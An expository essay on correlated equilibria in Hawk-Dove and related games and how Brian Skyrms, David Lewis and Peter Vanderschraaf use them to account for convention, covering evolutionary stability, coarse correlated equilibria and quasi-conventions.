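# Correlated equilibria without communication: how simple agents reach them, and Brian Skyrms's account of convention

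## Conflict games, correlated equilibria and evolving populations

A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of play where an outside event links the players' actions and no player gains by departing from her part. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. At a traffic light, for example, one driver sees red and stops, the other sees green and goes, and neither would do better by ignoring the light.

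Aumann had in mind players who calculate. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has argued that agents who calculate very little can reach the same kind of arrangement through natural selection or trial and error, without sending signals or agreeing to anything beforehand. Judging his argument takes a little game theory, starting with the kind of conflict these arrangements resolve.

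### Two versions of Hawk–Dove

In the game that economists usually call Chicken and biologists call Hawk–Dove, two parties want something that only one can have, such as a patch of territory or the right of way. Each can press her claim (Hawk) or yield (Dove). Two Hawks fight, and both do badly. A Hawk who meets a Dove takes the prize, and two Doves settle without harm. The game's defining feature is that each party does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

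In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) used the payoffs of game A. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| Game A | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Dove** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Game B comes from Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*.

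| Game B | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Dove** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The games look alike but differ in one important respect. In game A, two Doves earn more in total than a Hawk and a Dove (12 compared with 9), while in game B both pairs earn a total of 4.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of independent choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Each game has two such equilibria in pure strategies, meaning definite actions. In one, the row player is the Hawk and the column player is the Dove, and in the other the roles are reversed. In game A, the Dove would drop from 2 to 0 by pressing, and the Hawk would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding. In game B, the Dove would drop from 1 to 0 and the Hawk from 3 to 2. These equilibria are strict because any player who changes alone does worse.

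The third equilibrium is mixed. Each player randomises independently, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two actions. Suppose a player's opponent plays Hawk with probability p. In game A, Hawk then earns her 7(1 − p) and Dove earns her 2p + 6(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3, where each player expects 4 2/3. In game B, Hawk earns her 3(1 − p) and Dove earns her p + 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/2, where each player expects 1.5. Because the players are indifferent, a mixed equilibrium is never strict.

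All three equilibria have drawbacks. The two pure equilibria give the Hawk a higher payoff than the Dove, and nothing in the payoff table determines which player is the Hawk. The mixed equilibrium treats the players alike, but both play Hawk in one of nine meetings in game A and one of four in game B.

### Linking the choices

Aumann's way out was to drop the assumption that the players choose independently. Picture a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution that both players know, and who then privately tells each player her own action and nothing else. Write π(s,t) for the probability that the mediator draws s for a given player and t for the other, and u(s,t) for the first player's payoff when they play those actions. The distribution π is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action s that the mediator recommends with positive probability and every alternative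 s′,

Σₜ π(s,t) [u(s,t) − u(s′,t)] ≥ 0,

and if the same holds for the other player. The bracket is what the player would lose by switching from s to s′ when the other plays t. If one divides the whole sum by the total probability of s, the weights become the chances of each t given that she has heard s. So the inequality amounts to a simple test: having heard s, and expecting the other player to obey, can she do better than s? The equilibrium is strict if every alternative would leave her strictly worse off.

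In game A the test comes down to four conditions. A player who hears Hawk risks a collision, and obeying pays only if

π(Hawk, Dove) ≥ 2π(Hawk, Hawk) and π(Dove, Hawk) ≥ 2π(Hawk, Hawk),

with one condition for each player. A player who hears Dove may be passing up a chance to exploit another Dove, and obeying pays only if

2π(Dove, Hawk) ≥ π(Dove, Dove) and 2π(Hawk, Dove) ≥ π(Dove, Dove).

The first case uses a fair coin that makes the row player the Hawk on heads and the column player the Hawk on tails. The two outcomes with one Hawk and one Dove each have probability 1/2, so all four conditions hold strictly. Each player's average payoff is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

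If the mediator instead draws Hawk–Dove, Dove–Hawk and Dove–Dove with probability 1/3 each, the first pair of conditions becomes 1/3 ≥ 0 and the second becomes 2/3 ≥ 1/3. Both hold strictly, so this is also a strict correlated equilibrium. Each player's average payoff is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

The coin is as even-handed as the mixed equilibrium and rules out collisions, but in game A it gives a lower expected payoff than independent mixing, 4.5 against 4 2/3. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) mistakenly gives the mixed payoff as 4 1/3, which would put the coin ahead. Compared with the coin, mixing loses the pair 9 points in the one meeting out of nine where two Hawks collide and gains them 3 points in the four out of nine where two Doves meet, so the gains are slightly larger than the losses. In game B two Doves together get no more than a Hawk and a Dove, so mixing has no gains to offset the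 collisions, and the coin gives the higher payoff, 2 against 1.5.

Many correlated equilibria are inefficient. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, point out that people often forget the correlated equilibria that pay both players less than any even-handed average of Nash equilibria. Game A has some of these. If the mediator tells both players to play Hawk one time in five, and otherwise tells one to play Hawk and the other Dove, a player told to play Hawk has no reason to disobey, yet each averages only 3.6. The table shows the range for arrangements that treat the two players alike.

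| Arrangement in game A | Two Hawks | One of each | Two Doves | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst correlated equilibrium | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Independent mixing | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4 2/3 |
| One-third device | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.25 |

In both the best and the worst arrangements, one of the recommendations leaves its recipient indifferent between following it and deviating, so neither equilibrium is strict, unlike those produced by the coin and the one-third device.

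### What both players see and what only one knows

The coin and the one-third device differ in what each player knows. Suppose both players watch the same coin, and both know that they do. Each can then work out what both of them are supposed to do, and neither will go along unless her part is a best reply to the other's. So for each face of the coin the players must be at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and their overall payoffs must be an average of Nash payoffs. In game A the three Nash equilibria give the pair totals of 9, 9 and 9 1/3, so no public event, however many outcomes it has, can raise their expected total above 9 1/3, whereas the one-third device gives them 10.

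The extra comes from the meetings of two Doves, which are not a Nash equilibrium. If the mediator announced "Dove, Dove" to both players, each would switch to Hawk in the hope of getting 7. When the mediator speaks to each in private, a player who hears "Dove" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "Hawk" or "Dove". Obeying earns her (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns her (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, so she obeys, but only because she doesn't know what the other player heard.

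Aumann's original example worked without a mediator giving advice, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, their review of fifty years of work on the idea. A chance device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Aumann used a larger game with three actions for each player, but the same device works in Hawk-Dove. Player 1 plays Hawk if the device picks A, player 2 plays Hawk if it picks C, and otherwise each plays Dove. When it picks B, both play Dove, and neither knows that the other is doing so.

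A cue for Skyrms's agents is a feature of the situation that both observe and nobody sends, such as which of them arrived first, so it is public, like the coin. In game B, a cue that picks one Hawk and one Dove secures the pair 4 in total every time, which is the most any cell of the table gives them. In game A, a cue of that kind gives the players 4.5 each. It cannot get them the payoff of 5, and they would do better than 4.5 even by mixing independently.

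### Wider and narrower kinds of equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated optimin* (Seven 2026) gives the short proof. If the players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the other's action from hearing her own, so her action is still a best reply after she hears it. Averages of Nash equilibria, such as the coin, are also correlated equilibria. The one-third device shows that some correlated equilibria are not averages of Nash equilibria.

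One can loosen the requirement further. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial did so in 1978, and Peyton Young later supplied the name, coarse correlated equilibrium. Here each player must decide before the mediator speaks. She either commits to doing whatever the mediator recommends, or picks a fixed action and sticks to it. The distribution π is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no fixed action s′ tempts her away:

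Σᵣ,ₜ π(r,t) [u(r,t) − u(s′,t)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all her recommendations r as well as the other player's actions t. Skyrms compares the two concepts to a mediator and an arbitrator. Players hear a mediator's suggestion and can still refuse it. If they go to an arbitrator, they hand over the decision.

Any correlated equilibrium passes the coarse test, because adding up its inequalities over all the recommendations gives the coarse inequality. But a distribution that passes the coarse test need not be a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray give a game of Moulin and Vial's, with three actions for each player, in which the only correlated equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 3. A device that picks each of three outcomes with probability one third would give each player 4 on average, while a player who opted out beforehand could expect at most 8/3. Both players would therefore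 commit in advance to following the device. But one of the three recommendations gives the row player 2 when she could get 4 by disobeying, so after hearing it she would rather not have committed.

In Hawk–Dove that gap closes. Forges and Ray note that the two concepts coincide whenever every player has just two actions, and the proof takes a few lines. Let a player's actions be s and s′, and write out the coarse inequality against the fixed action s′. The terms in which the mediator recommends s′ anyway are all zero, since a player who commits to s′ changes nothing in those cases. What remains is

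Σₜ π(s,t) [u(s,t) − u(s′,t)] ≥ 0,

which is exactly the condition for obeying s in a correlated equilibrium. Swapping s and s′ gives the other condition. With two actions there is only one way to disobey each recommendation, so a commitment made in advance can't hide a temptation. With three actions, a fixed s′ replaces two different recommendations at once, and a loss on one can mask a gain on the other.

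Some of the simplest learning rules lead only to coarse correlated equilibria. These rules keep down a player's regret, which is how much more she would have earned had she played another action in past rounds. In a two-action game, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a full correlated equilibrium, so these rules are enough to reach one.

### From rational players to populations

In 1987 Aumann offered an explanation of why players would be at a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose the players start with the same probabilities over every way the world might be, including what each of them will do, and each then learns some private information and maximises her expected payoff given what she has learned. Aumann proved that the resulting pattern of actions must be a correlated equilibrium. Shared starting probabilities are a strong assumption. Duffy and Feltovich report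 that Faruk Gul objected in 1988 that they are hard to justify unless one describes some earlier stage at which the players came to share them.

Evolutionary game theory does not require players to have such beliefs or to reason at all. It starts from a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. Each member has a strategy, and payoffs are measured in offspring.

The first tool is a test of stability. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals so often hold back in their fights, and why the most aggressive types don't take over. They defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as a strategy that a small group of mutants cannot invade once the population has adopted it. Write u(s,m) for what s earns against m. A strategy s is an ESS if, for every other strategy m, either

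u(s,s) > u(m,s), or u(s,s) = u(m,s) and u(s,m) > u(m,m).

While mutants are rare, almost everyone's opponent is a native, so the strategy that does better against natives does better overall. If the two strategies do equally well against natives, the rare meetings with mutants break the tie. Skyrms notes in the chapter *Evolution* of *Signals* (2010) that mutants that lose this way fade away more slowly.

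Neither pure strategy passes the test in game B. Among Hawks, who earn 0 from one another, a mutant Dove earns 1. Among Doves, who earn 2, a mutant Hawk earns 3. The strategy of playing Hawk half the time does pass. Against it every strategy earns 1.5, so the second condition has to decide. Let the mutant m play Hawk with probability q. The half-and-half strategy earns 2.5 − 2q against the mutant, the mutant earns 2 − 2q² against itself, and the difference is

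2(q − 1/2)²,

which is positive for every q other than 1/2. Mutants that are too aggressive suffer in their fights with one another, and mutants that are too timid give up prizes they could have had.

Hawk–Dove has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, and in each of them one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. A single population cannot play either one, because two individuals who meet at random have no way to tell which of them is to be the Hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) says that the game has no Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which is true only of equilibria in which both players do the same thing.

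The ESS test leaves open how a population gets anywhere, and for that one needs a rule of change. The standard one is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let x be the share of Hawks, f(Hawk) their average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x [f(Hawk) − f̄].

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less. The same equation describes a simple kind of learning in a large population, where each person occasionally looks at someone else chosen at random and, if that person's strategy has a higher payoff, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The payoffs must then measure whatever people actually imitate, which Skyrms warns may have little to do with offspring.

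In game B a Hawk earns 3(1 − x) on average and a Dove earns 2 − x. Putting these into the equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The right-hand side is positive when Hawks make up less than half the population and negative when they make up more. Any population that starts with both Hawks and Doves therefore moves to half Hawks and stays there. If generations are discrete, each strategy's next share is its current share times its payoff divided by the average payoff, so a population with 10% Hawks goes to 13.6% in the next generation and 18% in the one after. A population of all Hawks or all Doves also stays put, but only because the other type is absent, and a few mutants are enough to change that. In game A the last factor becomes 1 − 3x, and the population settles at one third Hawks.

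So a single population without roles ends up with the same mix of strategies that independently randomising players would use, even if no individual randomises. In game B, a quarter of all meetings are fights between two Hawks, and everyone averages 1.5, compared with 2 under a shared cue. In game A, everyone averages 4 2/3, which is more than a shared cue would give them. Neither comparison affects the replicator equation, which depends only on how well each strategy present is doing in the current population.

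Duffy and Feltovich call the mixed strategy the only ESS of games like these, which is correct if the only strategies are Hawk, Dove and mixtures of the two. A mutant that plays Hawk when it arrives first and Dove when it arrives second falls outside that set. It plays Hawk half the time, like the population around it, but when two such mutants meet, they never both play Hawk.

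## What makes a correlated equilibrium a convention

The mutant that plays Hawk when it arrives first and Dove when it arrives second is a cue-follower, an agent that chooses between Hawk and Dove based on a cue. When two cue-followers meet, their actions are correlated. Theorists also use "correlation" for cases where like tends to meet like, or where one party signals to another. These arrangements work differently and can lead to opposite results, so it helps to separate them before asking which correlated equilibria count as conventions.

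### Cues, pairing and signals

Cue-followers can meet at random. They all have the same strategy, and their actions are correlated because both agents in a meeting see the same cue.

Actions can also be correlated because similar agents seek each other out or live close by. Skyrms worked out how this affects natural selection in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). The usual calculation weights a strategy's payoffs by how common each type of opponent is in the population. If pairing isn't random, the right weight is the chance of meeting each type given one's own type. Skyrms took the idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person weights each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act.

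Changing the weights can reverse the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other does. In Skyrms's example, two cooperators earn 0.9 each and two defectors earn 0.6 each. Suppose a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0. If a share x of the population cooperates and pairing is random, cooperators average 0.9x and defectors average 0.6 + 0.4x. Defectors always average more, so cooperation dies out. If cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, cooperators earn 0.9 and defectors earn 0.6, so cooperation takes over even though nobody meets the same opponent twice.

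Pairing doesn't have to be perfect for this. Suppose each agent meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A few cooperators in a population of defectors then earn about 0.9r, while the defectors earn about 0.6, so cooperation can spread from a small start only if r is above 2/3. With these payoffs, keeping cooperation going takes much less correlation than starting it. Once nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators earn about 0.9 and a rare defector earns about 0.6r + (1 − r), so the cooperators keep her out as long as r is above 1/4.

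The cooperation that non-random pairing produces is not a correlated equilibrium, however common it becomes. If a mediator told a player to cooperate, she would gain 0.1 by defecting against a cooperator and 0.6 against a defector, so she would never obey. The only correlated equilibrium of the game is mutual defection. Cooperators do well under non-random pairing because of whom they meet, but they would have earned more in every meeting by defecting.

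In Hawk–Dove, a cue pairs a Hawk with a Dove, so pairing like with like has the opposite effect. If Doves meet only Doves and Hawks meet only Hawks in game B, Doves earn 2, Hawks earn 0, and the Doves take over. Two Doves are not at an equilibrium, since either could get 3 by playing Hawk, and a rare Hawk can invade as soon as r falls below 1/3. Cue-followers also average 2 in game B, but they earn it in meetings between a Hawk and a Dove and don't depend on any process that sorts the population.

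Signals involve a choice that cues do not, because one player picks the signal before the other acts. A traffic light is a cue because neither driver controls it, even though engineers installed it. *Convention for One* (2026) describes the simplest signalling game. A sender observes which of two states the world is in and picks one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks one of two acts. Both earn 1 if the act suits the state and nothing otherwise. The signal carries information only once the players have settled on a use for it, so they need a convention of meaning before the signal can coordinate anything else.

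The difference matters most when the parties' interests conflict. In Hawk–Dove, each party wants the other to believe she will play Hawk, so she has a reason to signal this whatever she intends, and the other has a reason to ignore the signal. Order of arrival avoids this problem because neither party can change it.

### What agents still need when they cannot communicate

Skyrms's agents have to see the same cue, though they exchange no messages or promises and no mediator gives them private advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes a pedestrian who holds up traffic by crossing against a red light she hasn't noticed, even though all the motorists know what it is showing.

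The convention can survive occasional mistakes. Suppose each player is equally likely to have arrived first, and each independently misreads the cue with probability e. Then both press with probability e(1 − e), and both yield with the same probability. In game B, only the cases where both press lower the average payoff, so each player averages 2[1 − e(1 − e)]. That is 1.82 if players misread the cue one time in ten, and 1.5 if they misread it half the time, the same as they'd get by mixing independently. For any e below 1/2, a player who believes she arrived first is still more likely to face a Dove than a Hawk, so pressing remains her best reply. In game A, pressing is the better choice only if the chance of meeting another Hawk is below 1/3. That chance is 2e(1 − e), which reaches 1/3 when e is about 21%, so the convention withstands fewer mistakes there.

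The parties must also classify what they see in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used a dropped telephone call to show how this can fail. Suppose Ann calls Bob, the line drops, and Ann calls back while Bob waits. The next day Bob calls Ann and the line drops again. If Ann learned from the first call that she calls back, and Bob learned that the original caller does, both will follow precedent by dialing and get a busy signal.

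Lewis pointed out that any precedent fits countless descriptions, and that precedents guide people only because most people happen to notice the same few. More cases rule out some of these descriptions. For example, if the original caller has always called back, and this was sometimes Ann and sometimes Bob, "Ann calls back" no longer fits the record. Agents who don't reason also need to distinguish situations in the same way, because selection can favour "Hawk if first" only if they already respond to the difference between first and second, and draw the line in the same place.

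### Lewis's definition

Lewis wrote the book to explain how words could have their meanings by convention. W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, and the first speakers could hardly have agreed on a language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention can arise without an agreement, from a recurring situation in which people's interests mostly coincide and there is more than one good way to fit their actions together. He called this a coordination problem.

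His example came from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where for years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents soon began to follow a rule that the original caller called back and the other person waited. The practice lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs stopped. Other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the called party ring back, or the older person, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. In the terms used here, each rule relies on a cue. The residents' rule had a small advantage, since the original caller might still remember the number.

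Under Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone in the population follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. The preference has to arise because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is what Lewis called a proper coordination equilibrium, where "proper" means strict. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one person, herself or somebody else, had acted differently.

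The last clause goes well beyond Nash equilibrium, which concerns only what a player could gain by changing her own action. In the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives for the telephone case, the person who calls back gets 1, because she pays for the call, and the person who waits gets 2. If both dial or both wait, they each get 0. So when one dials and the other waits, both get 0 if either alone changes her action. Each therefore wants the other to keep to the rule, and the pattern is a coordination equilibrium even though their interests differ a little.

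Hawk–Dove fails this test. In game B, when one player is the Hawk and the other is the Dove, the Dove gets 1 but would get 2 if the Hawk alone yielded. The Dove would therefore prefer the Hawk to deviate, so the pattern is not a coordination equilibrium. Cue-following fails the test too. A cue-follower averages 2 against another cue-follower but would average 2.5 against someone who always yielded, so she would prefer the other player to switch to always yielding.

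The encyclopedia draws the same conclusion about an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which whoever already possesses a disputed item fights for it and the other gives way. But the encyclopedia's payoff table is flawed because it gives 1/2 to each of two fighters and nothing to someone who yields to a fighter, so fighting would always be the better choice and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The point about Lewis's definition still holds if yielding to a fighter is better than fighting back, as in game B.

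Lewis would probably have accepted the result. He considered a crowd whose members all dress alike, though many of them would like a badly dressed minority to sneer at. He refused to call this uniformity a convention because the members' interests conflict. He told readers who disagreed that he was analysing only his own concept of convention. But many rules about property and right of way settle conflicts of the Hawk–Dove kind, so a definition that excludes them is narrower than what most people mean by "convention".

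### Vanderschraaf's replacement

Peter Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, proposed that a convention is a correlated equilibrium that also meets a "public intentions criterion", which requires that every agent wants what she intends to do to be common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from merely shared knowledge with the example of a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she is the only one who knows, until a student says it aloud and they all learn that the others know it too.

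The criterion makes sense when two people want to meet for dinner but prefer different restaurants. Suppose both get 0 if they miss each other, and if they meet, the one whose favourite they chose gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they toss a coin to choose the restaurant, they average 1.5 each, compared with 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium, and however the coin lands, each wants the other to know where she is going. The one-third device in game A fails the criterion because it works only while neither player knows what the other has heard.

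Even a public coin fits the criterion awkwardly in Hawk–Dove. The player who has to yield gains nothing if the other player knows she will, and if he were unsure, he might yield too. So the criterion suits games that are mainly about coordination better than it suits conflicts.

Vanderschraaf's later definition, from 1998, deals with conflicts directly. As Skyrms explains in *Quasi-Conventions*, it drops Lewis's requirement that a lone deviation must hurt everybody. Stability requires only that it hurt the person who deviates. Under this definition, a convention is a strict correlated equilibrium together with common knowledge of the facts that keep people to it. Conventions are still arbitrary, as Lewis wanted, since "first presses, second yields" could have been "second presses, first yields".

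This adds two kinds of case to Lewis's list. One is rules that settle conflicts, where someone would gain if another person broke the rule. The other is behaviour that depends on a chance feature of the situation, such as a traffic light, and treats people evenly on average, although no single outcome does. Lewis gave examples of the second kind in his book, but he analysed them as ordinary Nash equilibria.

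Lewis and Vanderschraaf both require the parties to a convention to know certain things, and agents who learn by blind trial and error don't know them. Lewis allowed that a child might conform to the conventions of a language without having any reason to, but held that such a child is not a party to them. By that standard, a population of Skyrms's simplest agents has no conventions, however stable its behaviour.

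Some philosophers think that Lewis's conditions for a convention are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Tyler Burge, who imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that no other language is possible. Their language is surely conventional, even though they don't know that there is an alternative. Burge argued that it is conventional because history could have gone another way and a different language would have taken about as much effort to learn. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked Lewis's requirement of common knowledge.

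If Burge is right, one can drop the demands on knowledge and define a correlated convention as a strict correlated equilibrium that a population follows although another would have served. Skyrms's agents can have conventions in this sense. As *Convention for One* recounts, Margaret Gilbert defines a convention as a principle that a group has jointly accepted, so that its members ought to follow it. By that definition, a population that merely drifts into a pattern has no convention. Ruth Millikan requires only that people reproduce a pattern because of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. A cue rule arguably qualifies, since its mirror image would work just as well and only history explains why the population has this one. Skyrms's question is how the pattern arises without agreement, and that question is the same whether or not one calls the result a convention.

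### Is it only a Nash equilibrium of a larger game?

One can object that Vanderschraaf's change is only a change of description. In the telephone case, we can let the players choose among four plans instead of single actions, where a plan covers what to do as the original caller and what to do as the person called. If a player is equally often in each role and everyone else follows the Oberlin rule, following it too earns her 1.5 on average. Always waiting earns 1, always dialling earns 0.5, and doing the reverse of the rule earns 0. So the rule is a strict Nash equilibrium of the game of plans, and describing it doesn't require a new concept.

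Lewis himself did essentially this. The two people do different things if the available actions are described as "call back" and "wait", but they do the same thing if the actions are described as "call back if and only if you were the original caller" and "call back if and only if you were not". He saw no reason to think one description more basic than the other.

The objection is mathematically correct. In general, if players can choose any plan that depends on what they observe, a strict correlated equilibrium of the original game is a strict Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which they choose those plans. Skyrms accepts this but replies that a mixed Nash equilibrium is likewise a pure equilibrium of a different game, in which the players choose among randomising devices, and nobody concludes that mixed and pure equilibria are the same idea. For a fixed game, mixed Nash equilibrium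 is a more general concept than pure, and correlated equilibrium is more general than mixed.

Another reason to consider the smaller game is that the larger game includes a particular cue, which the conflict itself does not determine. Two people who want the same patch of ground could go by who arrived first, who is taller or who is standing to the north. Each cue gives a different larger game with its own equilibria. Starting from one of these games assumes that both people attend to the same cue, which is part of what an account of convention has to explain.

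### A traffic light with a yellow phase

If we accept a larger game with plans, we might accept other larger games too. In one of them, the players commit beforehand to let the chance device decide for them. The strict Nash equilibria of that game are strict coarse correlated equilibria of the original, which Skyrms calls quasi-conventions. *Quasi-Conventions* examines whether these also count as conventions.

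Hawk–Dove can't supply a test case, because with two actions the coarse equilibria and the correlated equilibria are the same. Skyrms therefore gives his drivers a third action, proceeding with caution. The game is the same for both drivers, so one driver's payoffs are enough to describe it:

| Her action | Other driver goes | Other driver takes care | Other driver stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0 | 3 | 7 |
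| **Caution** | 1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The light shows green to one driver and red to the other two-thirds of the time, with each driver equally likely to get the green. For the remaining third it shows yellow to one and red to the other, again with equal chances. The law is to go on green, stop on red and take care on yellow. A driver who obeys gets 7 on green, 6 on yellow, and 2 whenever her light is red, so her average is

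(2/6)(7) + (1/6)(6) + (3/6)(2) = 26/6,

or about 4.33. Suppose instead that she ignores the light and always does the same thing, while the other driver obeys. The other driver goes a third of the time, takes care a sixth of the time and stops half the time. Always going then earns her 4, always taking care earns 3.68, and always stopping earns 3. (Skyrms gives 16/6 for always stopping, but the sum comes to 18/6. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.) Nobody would choose a fixed action over the light, so obedience is a strict coarse correlated equilibrium.

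But a driver who sees yellow knows that the other driver has a red light and will stop. Taking care gives her 6, and going gives her 7. She prefers to go, so obedience is not a correlated equilibrium.

The example proves that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't show why a quasi-convention would be useful, because the commitment to take care on yellow brings the drivers no benefit. The driver at the red light gets 2 whether the other driver goes or takes care. If everybody treated yellow as green, nobody would lose anything and each driver would average 4.5 instead of 4.33. With these payoffs, the drivers would be better off with an ordinary two-colour light.

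*Quasi-Conventions* has a better case, from work by Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta:

| | Y | Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **A** | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here C is worse than A for the row player whatever the other does, and Y is worse than X for the column player. With C and Y removed, B is worse than A and Z is worse than X, so rational players end up at A and X with 3 each. That is the only correlated equilibrium. Now suppose a fair coin chooses between B with Y and C with Z. Each player averages 3.5, and one who opts out beforehand can expect no more than 2.5, so both would sign up. But when the coin selects C and Z, the row player gets 2 and could get 4 by playing A. When it selects B and Y, the column player is in the same position. Here commitment lets both players do better on average than they could at any correlated equilibrium,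 but after the toss one of them always wishes she hadn't committed.

The same pattern can arise when people contribute to a shared good. In a game Skyrms takes from Hervé Moulin and colleagues, Xena contributes x and Yvette contributes y. Xena's payoff is x + 4y − (x + y)² and Yvette's is y + 4x − (x + y)², so each benefits more from the other's contribution than from her own. They agree to flip a coin, with the loser contributing 1 and the winner nothing. The loser gets 0 and the winner gets 3, an average of 1.5. After the flip, the loser would rather contribute only 0.5. If both expected this, the contributor would get 0.25 and the other 1.75, and the average would fall to 1, which is also the average at every Nash equilibrium of the game.

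This second case is not quite what Skyrms needs, because it isn't strict. If Xena never contributes while Yvette follows the coin, Xena gets 3 half the time and 0 half the time, which again averages 1.5, so she has no reason either to leave the arrangement or to join it.

### Strains of commitment

In all these arrangements, someone may have to carry out a part that she now has good reason to refuse. Skyrms calls this "strains of commitment", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used it against utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the greatest total welfare. He argued that a society might agree to such an arrangement in advance, but that it could involve inequalities so large that the people at the bottom would not keep to the agreement.

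Ken Binmore turned the argument into a model. Two parties each demand a share of something, and each gets what it demands if the demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. Every division that uses up the whole is a strict Nash equilibrium, since asking for less gets a party less and asking for more gets it nothing. Suppose people choose a division without knowing which party they will be, with an equal chance of being either. As John Harsanyi noted, someone who maximises her expected welfare will then choose the division with the greatest total welfare, even if it is very unequal.

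Up to this point, the utilitarian division could be a convention in Lewis's sense. Binmore then added the right to call for a new agreement at any time, which makes everyone choose again without knowing who they will be. Whoever gets the least from an unequal division now has a reason to call for a new agreement, because another draw might give her the largest share. Nobody has such a reason under an equal division. The instability of unequal divisions comes entirely from this right, so the argument's strength depends on whether people in real societies have anything like it.

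A member can get out of a quasi-convention by not doing her part. Skyrms gives the example of a group that assigns jobs by lot, one of them so unpleasant that a member would rather leave than do it. Everyone is happy to join the draw, and the loser will probably do the job if it is not too bad, but she may walk away if it is bad enough. A reader of his paper suggested the fable of the mice who agree to draw lots to decide who will hang a bell on the cat, but the bell is still not hung after the draw.

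The philosopher Edward McClennen would say that a rational loser does the job, because on his theory rational people stick to the plans they choose. He illustrates this with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and sail safely past, but knows that the song will make him want to steer for the rocks. A myopic chooser listens and steers for the rocks. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and has himself tied to the mast or blocks his ears. A resolute chooser listens with his hands free and sails on because that was the plan. In a society of resolute people, the losers of a lottery would do their part, and coarse correlated equilibrium would be the natural concept to use. McClennen granted that real people are often less resolute than this, and he thought they should train themselves to do better.

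Computer scientists have a different reason not to worry about the strains. Skyrms remarks that the software agents they design are resolute because they do what they are programmed to do. Coarse correlated equilibria can give such agents higher payoffs than correlated ones, and simple learning rules reach them easily, so they have become a standard topic in algorithmic game theory. Skyrms's remark applies to a program that fixes the agent's response to each recommendation, but a program that revises its responses according to their payoffs can learn to disobey when disobeying yields more, much as a driver can learn to go on yellow.

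Skyrms sides with Vanderschraaf. He assumes a society of people who are at least roughly rational and who value keeping a commitment only as far as it serves them. In such a society, quasi-conventions that aren't also correlated equilibria are unstable, and he concludes that they are not conventions in their own right. McClennen could reply that Skyrms is assuming his conclusion, since he leaves resolute choice out of what it means to be rational.

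Quasi-conventions can still survive as parts of a genuine convention. If a group has a strong norm of honouring lotteries, and people who break it lose more in later dealings than they gain by breaking it, the loser of a draw has a selfish reason to do her part. The norm is then a genuine convention. Skyrms admits that one can rescue almost any behaviour by placing it in a suitable larger game, so he limits the claim to settings where such a norm really exists.

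He finds some support in a theorem by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna about players who meet repeatedly and see each other's actions only imperfectly. Any average payoffs that such players can sustain are also payoffs of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the game played once, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching to a fixed action. The less clearly the players see each other's actions, the smaller that amount has to be. The theorem limits what repeated play can achieve, but it doesn't show that repetition will sustain any particular quasi-convention. To show that, one would still have to find the norm and the penalties behind it.

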